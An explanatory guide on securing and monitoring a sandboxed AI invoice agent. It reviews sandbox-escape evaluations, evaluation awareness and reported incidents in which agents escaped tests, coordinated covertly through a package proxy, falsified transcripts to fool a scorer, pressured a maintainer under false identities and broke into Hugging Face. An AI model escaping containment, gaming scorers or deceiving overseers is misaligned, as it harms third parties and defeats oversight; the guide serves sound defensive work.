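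Shaw measured these delays on one laptop, and they include the time taken to make the decision and write the log entry. At 91.8 milliseconds per call, five calls through the gateway would add less than half a second to the processing of an invoice. Because this delay is so small, the information available at each checkpoint matters far more in deciding where to put the invoice agent's checks.

### Changes between the check and the action

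Suppose a person approves a $4,900 draft in the afternoon and the finance system pays it the next morning. If someone cancels the order overnight, the payment is wrong even though the approval was correct when it was given. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Holding approved payments overnight gives people time to catch mistakes, but it also makes it more likely that circumstances will change before the payment is made.

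In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks that needed at least two tool calls and judged that 56 could involve acting on information that had changed since the agent read it. Their automatic detector used only the tools' descriptions and found at most a quarter of these problems.

They also tried rewriting the user's request and merging pairs of tools into one. Together with the detector, these measures lowered the share of runs with such a problem from 12% to 8%. Merging tools cut the average time between the two steps from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, because the model no longer had to run between them. This gives another program less time to make a change between the steps, but it can still make one in 0.08 seconds.

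The finance system can close the gap for its own records by checking and paying in a single operation that no other change can interrupt. It should check that the order is still open and that the amount and the supplier's bank account match what the person approved. *LEANGUARD* similarly limits each confirmation to one use, for a specific call and a specific state of the data. To test the finance system's check, the company can approve a dummy draft, change its order and confirm that the system refuses to pay.

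### Limits that nobody wrote down

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and looked for gaps between them. One concerns the problem just described. Researchers study outdated checks on files and web pages separately from MCP tools that change after approval, although in both cases the agent relies on a check that no longer holds. The company can also test the second case by changing a test tool's definition after approval and confirming that the gateway refuses the tool.

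None of the papers on isolation or access control compared the two approaches on the same test. A company can't learn from them whether a better sandbox or a stricter gateway would prevent more harm, or how much more the two would prevent together, so it has to test the combination it runs.

Designers also tend to test their defenses against attacks they wrote themselves. One paper in the review instead collected 1,709 real denylists, which name forbidden commands and permit everything else. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists failed, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation or access-control papers tested its own defense against those bypasses. The failure rates are also strong support for using allowlists, which permit only the commands they name.

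According to Rashidi, every enforcement paper assumes that the policy is correct. The tests in the invoice agent's table rely on the same assumption, because they compare the system with statements the company wrote. If the company meant the ceiling to be $500 but wrote $5,000, every test will pass. They also don't cover permitted actions that nobody requested. In another study in the review, Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the prompt no longer stated the limits of the task.

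Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so some of these gaps may be smaller than they appear. A company can reduce the gap in policy writing without waiting for research. Someone from the accounts department who did not write the rules should read the list of statements and look for harms that none of them would prevent.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the company runs 300 trials and none of them fails. If each trial has the same chance *p* of exposing a failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

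*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If about 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such series of trials would have no failures. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

With 200 drafts a day, a failure rate of up to 1% could still mean up to two failures a day on average.

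The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the calls the system will receive. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same call every time, so repeating one call 300 times counts as only one trial. In Shaw's study, the hook handled 88 of the original cases correctly in each of five runs. Counting those 440 passes as independent trials would put the failure rate below 0.7%, but the hook failed every time a generated case included the unusual value it could not process.

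An adversary who knew about that fault could use it in every call, and the failure rate would then be 100%. The bound therefore applies only to accidents during ordinary work, and only if the trials resemble that work.

When testing a fixed rule, varying the inputs is more useful than repeating the same test. Testers should try values just inside and just outside each limit, empty and missing fields, and unusual but valid values. Many repetitions are useful when the result can vary between attempts, such as when two drafts arrive together or a model reviews an action.

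### What a proof adds and what it leaves out

Formal verification can cover every input. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the program meets it, usually with a computer checking each step. A policy engine is a good candidate because it is fairly small and gives the same output for the same input.

Cedar's developers wrote a simple model of their engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved, among other things, that the model refuses any request that no rule permits and that a prohibition always overrides a permission. No finite set of tests could establish this for every possible policy and request.

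The engine that customers use is a separate program, written in Rust and about nine times as long as the model. The proofs do not cover it directly, so the developers generate millions of random policies and requests and check that the model and the engine give the same answers. Some parts of the engine have no model, including the parser, which reads the policies. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found 21 more, six of them through tests of the parser. Disselkoen and colleagues combined proofs with testing because they judged that the tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet ready.

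*LEANGUARD* avoids the gap between model and product by running its decision procedure in Lean, so the proof applies to the code that makes the decision. Its guarantee still depends on several things outside the proof:

- The rules must be right. A language model helped to draft them and people corrected them by hand, and the proof cannot reveal a mistake or an omission in that work.
- The software that supplies facts about orders and customers must report them accurately.
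- Every call that matters must pass through the engine.
- Other software must correctly interpret a conversation as a customer's consent.

The engine also does not check what the agent writes to the user, so it can't stop harm caused by the text of a reply.

Proofs about operating systems are limited in similar ways. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that it behaves as specified and keeps programs separate. The proofs assume that the hardware, the startup code and some low-level instructions work correctly. One proof shows that secrets do not leak between programs, but according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it does not cover timing leaks, where a program learns something from how long an operation takes.

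A proof could show that the invoice agent's policy engine never permits a draft above $5,000, but not that the harness named the right supplier, that the gateway converted euros correctly or that the finance system refuses other callers. The company should choose an engine with such a proof if it can, and then spend most of its testing time on the connections to that engine.

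## Testing how AI agents behave at the limits

The tests in the invoice agent's table leave out the model, but the model's behavior still matters because no set of tests finds every fault. The harm from an undiscovered fault depends partly on whether the agent looks for a way past the limit and what it does next.

### Soundness, ability and inclination

The company can ask whether the limit that keeps the agent's scripts out of other suppliers' invoices is sound, whether the agent could exploit a weakness in it, and whether the agent would try. A good answer to one question is only weak evidence about the others. For example, a badly configured folder may stay private for a year only because no task gave the agent a reason to open it.

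| Question | How to test it | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Is the limit sound? | A fixed program attempts the forbidden action | The limit stopped that attempt in that configuration |
| Can the agent get past a weak limit? | Testers tell the agent to get out of a disposable sandbox with a known weakness | The agent failed with the time and tools it had, though a newer model might succeed |
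| Does the agent try? | Testers give the agent ordinary work and leave something useful beyond a weak limit | The agent rarely tries under those conditions |

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that frontier models could reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). A company should therefore assume that a capable agent can exploit an ordinary configuration mistake.

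An agent's inclination to break a limit is harder to measure than its ability to do so. Testers can't learn how often an agent would choose to break the limit if they tell it to, so they have to give it a different task and see whether it does.

### How Siren works

Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to test how AI agents behave at the limits of a sandbox. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that the agent gets a routine task in a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, and that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

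According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Siren has 26 flawed environments, including Linux namespaces, Docker containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. All the flawed sandboxes run inside a hardened outer sandbox, so an agent that escapes one can't affect real systems.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the tasks come from software development and operations. Some add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but none includes permission to leave the sandbox. The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, and Anthropic ran the same ones on six Claude models without the safeguards used in its released products.

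Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of behavior:

- Reaching outside means that the agent accesses something beyond the sandbox or tries to.
- Use of outside material means that the agent actually uses what it finds there.
- Misaligned use means that the agent uses the material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows.

The newest models tested, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models of the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused outside material in 0.6% to 1.6% of all scenarios (roughly 10 to 27 scenarios per model), compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% (roughly 440 scenarios) for Mythos 5.

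Two things make the high rate of reaching outside less alarming. Anthropic treats a clear statement of the sandbox's rules as a separate mitigation, so agents in the main test could cross a boundary that nobody had told them about. Looking in a folder to see what is there is also a normal part of operations work. But the invoice agent could do harm just by opening another supplier's invoice, because that supplier's prices would then be in the prompt and could influence a later step. The company should therefore count attempts to reach outside as well as misuse.

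A second evaluation, with more than 1,800 scenarios, had similar results. Faisal reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them. The rate was 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. According to 杨, its researchers think that training on examples and tasks that involve respecting boundaries may have contributed.

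### What made agents stay inside

Anthropic tested three mitigations. First, it named the type of sandbox in the agent's standing instructions and added six rules, including one to stop and say so when the task needed something the agent had not been given. Second, it gave the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Third, it tested whether auto mode, its model-based reviewer, would have blocked the harmful commands. The auto mode figure comes from Cross (2026), *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*.

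| Mitigation | Result |
|---|---|
| Stating the sandbox's type and rules | Reaching outside fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model |
| A tool for reporting weaknesses | Reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| Auto mode, applied to recorded runs | It blocked the first command that fetched or read the restricted material in 96% to 100% of cases of misaligned use |
| All three together | Reaching outside fell to between 0% and 3.7%; misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

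According to 杨, the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios before the rules were stated and in about 2% or fewer afterward, a drop of about 90% or more. The 68% reduction must therefore belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. As in Uppala's study of forbidden tools, how well a written rule works depends on the model.

The auto mode result has two weaknesses. Anthropic used Siren both to tune and to test auto mode, so the reviewer may do worse on situations it was not tuned for. A replay also can't show whether the agent would have stopped after a refusal or tried something else.

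Other wording in the prompt also affected how often agents reached outside. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most 6 points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An administrator could easily write "Check everywhere before you give up on an invoice" to encourage diligence, but an agent may interpret it as permission to reach outside.

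These findings suggest two easy changes to the invoice agent. Its prompt should state that it works in a sandbox, name the current supplier's folder as the only source of invoices, and tell it to stop if it needs anything else. The tool that passes an invoice to a clerk should include "needs a file or permission the agent lacks" in its fixed list of reasons, so that stopping is a normal way to finish the task.

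### Why the rates do not predict real use

Each Siren scenario combines a weak sandbox, a task that is easier with outside help, and bait within reach. These conditions rarely occur together in real work, and their exact frequency is unknown. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and misuses outside material in 1.6% of situations like Siren's. The company could expect about three cases a day if every invoice created such a situation, but about one case in 300 working days if only one invoice in a thousand did. This unknown frequency affects the forecast far more than whether the misuse rate is 0.6% or 1.6%.

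The real rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate for other reasons. Anthropic switched off its product safeguards for the test, which probably raised the measured rates. But the scenarios test temptation during routine work, and the invoice agent also has to handle documents from people who may be trying to manipulate it, which could make its real rate higher. The results cover only Claude models.

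An observed failure rate of zero needs the same caution as a series of trials on a fixed rule with no failures. With no failures in 1,700 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.2%. Siren's scenarios are not independent, because they are variations on 26 environments and a limited set of tasks, so the true bound is higher.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a personal commentary, reports that Anthropic raised this possibility about the newer models' results in Siren.

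*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which AISI ran the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the company's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioral tests, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. The awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate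 of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, which is needed to correct test results for it.

One small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did cheat in a different task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 was also not among the models in Siren's published results. Still, a model that cheats less when told of a test could score better on an obvious trap than its ordinary behavior warrants.

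A model that believes nothing in a test is real may take more risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude was connected to the internet by mistake, and it gained unauthorized access to real systems. Suspecting a test can also improve a model's behavior, so a company can't assume that test awareness always biases results in the same direction.

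### What agents did with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes agent behavior that had consequences outside a test. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off filters that the models' developers use to prevent misuse in cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations.

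AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That is a high rate, but the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the task, so the faulty prompt does not explain every case.

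The agents used a permission that AISI had granted for another purpose. None escaped from a sandbox, and AISI saw none try to break out of its own. AISI had not told them to avoid using the open internet in this way, because it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. The sandbox would have passed a test of whether agents could break out, because the fault was that the permitted interface allowed too much.

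AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. The newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

### Why a well-behaved model does not repair a weak sandbox

A model's good behavior affects only its own decisions, but a sandbox also has to contain code the model never decided to run. If a malicious invoice file exploits a flaw in the library that reads it, the attacker's code can run even though the model wrote a harmless script. An injected instruction can also make the model believe that a harmful step is part of its task. Siren's low rates of misaligned use apply to neither case.

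Better behavior may also encourage a company to take larger risks. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but agents now have more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, access that the company would have rejected a year earlier.

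Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. Siren's drop in misaligned use from 25.8% to 1.6% is about sixteenfold. If the company responded by giving the agent access to systems where a failure would cause 20 times the loss, its expected loss would rise, even if Siren's rates applied exactly.

According to 杨, Anthropic says that its mitigations do not replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its weaknesses. AISI also concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. AISI now plans finer network controls for its cybersecurity tests and requires a reason for granting internet access.

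### A behavior test for the invoice agent

The company can build a small version of Siren from its own work. It needs a test copy of the system with dummy data, inside a separate sandbox that blocks all contact with live systems. Testers then loosen one limit in the copy, for instance by making a second dummy supplier's batch readable, and give the agent an invoice that it could match more easily by using information from that batch. The invoice should read like a real one, with nothing that hints at a test.

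For each run, testers record whether the agent opened the other batch or tried to, whether it used what it found, and whether its instructions could reasonably have allowed that. They should run the same cases with and without the written rules, and include ordinary invoices to check that the rules have not made the agent pass everything to a clerk. A few hundred runs are enough to show a large difference between two prompts or models, but not to estimate how often a rare failure happens.

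The company should repeat the test before changing models, because rates of misaligned use differed at least sixteenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, despite their shared name. If a new model never opens the other batch in the test, the company may have reason to prefer it, but the live sandbox should still contain only one supplier's invoices.

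## Monitoring, patching and stopping a running system

Tests show whether the invoice agent's limits held on the day of the test. After that, updates change the software, researchers publish new flaws in it, and suppliers send invoices that nobody planned for. The company therefore has to monitor the agent, keep patching the components that confine it, and be able to stop it quickly. In mid-2026, OpenAI had several warnings that agents in its test environment were getting past their limits. It let the tests continue, and the agents broke into another company.

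### Reconstructing one action

Suppose a supplier reports that the company paid it $4,900 for a $490 bill. The finance system's log shows that the agent's account created the draft and that an employee approved it, but not where the wrong amount came from. To find out, an investigator needs five kinds of record.

| Record | Kept by | What it shows about this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Harness | Which clerk started the batch, what the clerk asked for and which invoices the agent received |
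| Tool call | Harness and gateway | The amount, supplier and order number that the model put in the call |
| Policy decision | Gateway | Which version of the rules applied and why the call passed |
| Network decision | Outbound proxy | Every destination the scripts tried to reach, including the refused ones |
| Result | Harness and finance system | What each script and tool returned to the model, and which draft now exists |

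If the script output $4,900, it either misread the invoice or followed an instruction in the invoice. If the script output $490 and the tool call contained $4,900, the model changed the figure. All five records should carry the same batch number, because timestamps alone may not distinguish two batches that ran at the same time.

Codex can export most of this. OpenAI says the exports cover user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and the network proxy's decisions to allow or block connections. OpenAI's sample configuration turns on prompt recording with a separate setting, which a company should check before it needs the prompts.

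Ordinary security logs show that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to connect, but not what the user asked for or what the agent was trying to do. When security software on an OpenAI laptop reports that Codex did something unusual, a second AI agent reads the Codex logs and sends its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected behavior, a harmless mistake or something worse.

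That second agent reads text that an attacker may have written, so it should be able to read the invoice agent's logs and write a report, and do nothing else. Anthropic ran into a similar problem after the exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt. Staff shared the prompt on the company's internal chat, then realized that some internal agents read the chat. They added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

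### Whether the agent can falsify its own record

The harness's transcript is the most detailed record of a run, but an agent may be able to falsify parts of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents in the OpenAI incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and had found a way to run a different command from the one shown in the transcript.

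OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both findings could be correct, since a log can accurately record a misleading command. Either way, the company should check the transcript against the records of the gateway, the outbound proxy and the finance system, which the agent's code can't change.

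### What isolation hides

Isolating an agent can also hide it from monitoring. For example, a company's security software can't inspect the virtual machine Cowork runs in. Event logs retrieved afterward help an investigation but can't interrupt an action. Anthropic also warns that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. Logging the tool's result as well would preserve the text that misled the agent, but it wouldn't prevent the leak.

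Defenders may have little time to respond. In the OpenAI incident, the agents went from running code on one of the victim's machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A team that collected its logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, counted about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it and said that most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). A monitor that reported only successful actions would have missed much of the evidence. Hugging Face also warned that agents greatly increase the volume of evidence defenders have to interpret.

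The invoice agent is easier to monitor because it does so little. Its scripts have no network access, so any attempt to connect is worth an alert. Alerts should also cover calls to tools that aren't on the agent's list, repeated drafts above the ceiling, and gaps in the logs. gVisor hides the scripts from the host's process list, so the company should turn on gVisor's own monitoring and send its alerts to the security team as they occur. The company can also plant decoys, such as a dummy payroll file that no legitimate task would open. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind to its research systems.

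### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to check whether its models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the test with some safeguards off, in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so they could use a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software packages from public sites. For many agents, the proxy was the only permitted connection outside the sandbox, although OpenAI gave some other workloads limited web access.

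The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted itself. It had flaws that nobody had reported. Many workloads shared the proxy and used the same credentials for it. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another could leave messages there without exploiting any flaw.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for one another in the package proxy, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed both in late May, but OpenAI did not open a security incident |
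| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the proxy | Investigated an alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the proxy until it failed | Took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7–9 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
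| July 10–13 | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its production systems | Did not detect the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. By its account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

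METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, so most never used the board. The agents that used it had often received impossible tasks. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

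For METR's investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable. The investigation covered July 7 to 13 almost entirely and did not include checking OpenAI's report. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, though a company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

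### Why the warnings did not stop it

OpenAI had detected the problem twice before the attack. The responders on June 27 recognized that agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a route through the network. But the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They treated the incident as a compromised server, repaired it, and let the same kind of test start again.

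OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI already used monitors of this kind elsewhere, but did not run them on these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident to recognize the behavior it had just studied. Another alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on June 27.

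OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The pause rule is probably the more useful change because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure, whereas in June the run continued although nobody had shown that it was safe.

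The accounts department can go further and stop the agent before investigating, because a false alarm only delays some invoices. If an agent that drafts 200 payments in an eight-hour day keeps running during a half-hour investigation, it could add about a dozen more drafts to check.

Operators should also monitor tasks that the agent can't finish. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were more likely to use the board. The harness should therefore pass an invoice to a clerk after a set number of failed attempts and report any batch that takes far longer than usual.

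### Patching known flaws and preparing for unknown ones

On July 19, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw and a way to exploit it were already public, and OpenAI could have prevented this by patching the machine. The break-in at Hugging Face was separate and relied on flaws that nobody had reported. No patch existed for the unknown flaws in the package proxy when the agents first used them.

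OpenAI rebuilt the package proxy and put it back online early on July 6. Less than two days later, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Fixing one flaw in a component does not show that the component is sound. After the second failure, OpenAI removed the proxy from that research environment.

The invoice agent's sandbox already leaves out package downloads for this reason. The remaining components are the host's kernel, gVisor, the outbound proxy, the gateway, its rule evaluator, the finance connector and the Python libraries. Each needs a named person who follows its security notices and installs the fixes. The company can't leave this to the supplier. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one sandbox product had kept its engine unchanged for 471 days.

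The usual argument for delaying a patch is that it may break something. When a flaw is serious, the accounts department can avoid running either a vulnerable agent or an untested patch by stopping the agent until someone has installed and tested the fix. Clerks can process urgent invoices by hand in the meantime. A few days of slower work is acceptable if the flaw would let a script out of the sandbox, but a flaw in a feature that the company has turned off can wait for the next regular update.

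### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found incidents of its own, in which Claude had reached real systems from hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* covers the first three, each at a different organization. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so Claude did not have to break out of it.

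CyberScoop reports that the three models involved responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the targets as real and continued, Mythos 5 concluded despite these signs that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased model stopped. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days could not have found the January incident in August.

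Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder group of cases in October. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of the cases.

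| Incidents | What gave the agents access | Main failure | What could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Unknown flaws in a permitted service | Software flaws, then a weak response to warnings | Stopping the run after the May or June warning |
| Anthropic, four cybersecurity tests | A connection that was supposed to be absent | Misconfiguration | Trying to contact an outside server before each test |
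| Anthropic, cases reported in October | Mostly internet access that the work allowed | Access and instructions that were too loose | Narrower destinations and an alert for form submissions |

The difference matters when choosing a repair. No patch would have prevented the four cybersecurity incidents, because the software worked as configured. A simple connection test should have exposed the configuration mistake. The same test would have passed at OpenAI, where the sandboxes did block direct connections. To find OpenAI's problem in advance, someone would have had to attack the package proxy itself or ask what an agent could do if the proxy failed.

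Both repairs were still needed even though newer models behaved better. When Anthropic ran newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions much less often, but still at what the company calls concerning rates. The models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

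### Removing the internet and halting jobs

Both companies responded by removing access. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had added real-time monitoring, hardened its sandboxes and tightened its controls on training. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures were in place.

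OpenAI is also cutting off internet access during frontier model training, Campbell (2026) reported on October 23 in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, OpenAI set out its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

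The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, but the delay before that is likely to be much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaced concerning activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour before the order came. This makes the automatic stop more important, because it removes the human delay for the one event that should never happen.

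Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. A script can keep running after the model that wrote it has stopped, and a payment draft stays in the finance system. To shut everything down, the company has to know everything that is running. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, then found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

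Revoking credentials has a similar weakness. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a study of agents that exchange trade documents, points out that withdrawing an agreement ends an agent's authority only if the system checks for withdrawal at each decision. If the gateway checks a credential only at the start of a batch, an agent whose credential is revoked midway can continue until the batch ends.

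### Whether sandboxing is enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) after these incidents. He says he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. He harshly criticizes OpenAI for doing nothing about the May warning and for rebuilding the proxy's machine in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

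Green thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding more agent activity on public websites. The problem also continued after the July repairs. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot.

These facts count against relying on a sandbox alone, and so do the results of a later test. In October, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. OpenAI had strengthened these machines after a serious incident, with far more money and expertise than an accounts department has.

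The best reply is that the incidents were largely failures to build and run a sandbox properly. Isolation can be much stronger than in a sandbox that shares a package proxy with hundreds of others and whose operators leave it running after an alert. Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, so its incidents are weak evidence of how well a closed one would work. OpenAI's test attackers also found their escapes before the company resumed training, which is the purpose of such testing.

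Making a model less inclined to attack is an even weaker safeguard than containing it. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and one agent's discovery was enough to help many others. Lee and Lee conclude that only the boundary OpenAI could enforce confined the agents, whatever task OpenAI had intended for them.

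The reply is persuasive about sandboxing as a method, but it depends on the sandbox being run well, and that was what failed. It also suits AI developers better than other companies. OpenAI can train a model offline, but an agent that drafts payments has to reach the finance system. The invoice agent's scripts can run offline, and the company has to monitor the one route that remains.

### A response sequence for the invoice agent

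The company should write down the sequence before launch, with a name and a deputy for each step.

1. **Stop it.** Any clerk or member of the security team can do this without permission. One command makes the harness stop calling the model, the gateway refuse all the agent's calls and the outbound proxy refuse all its connections. The command also pauses the sandbox. It must not trigger the usual cleanup, which would destroy the evidence.

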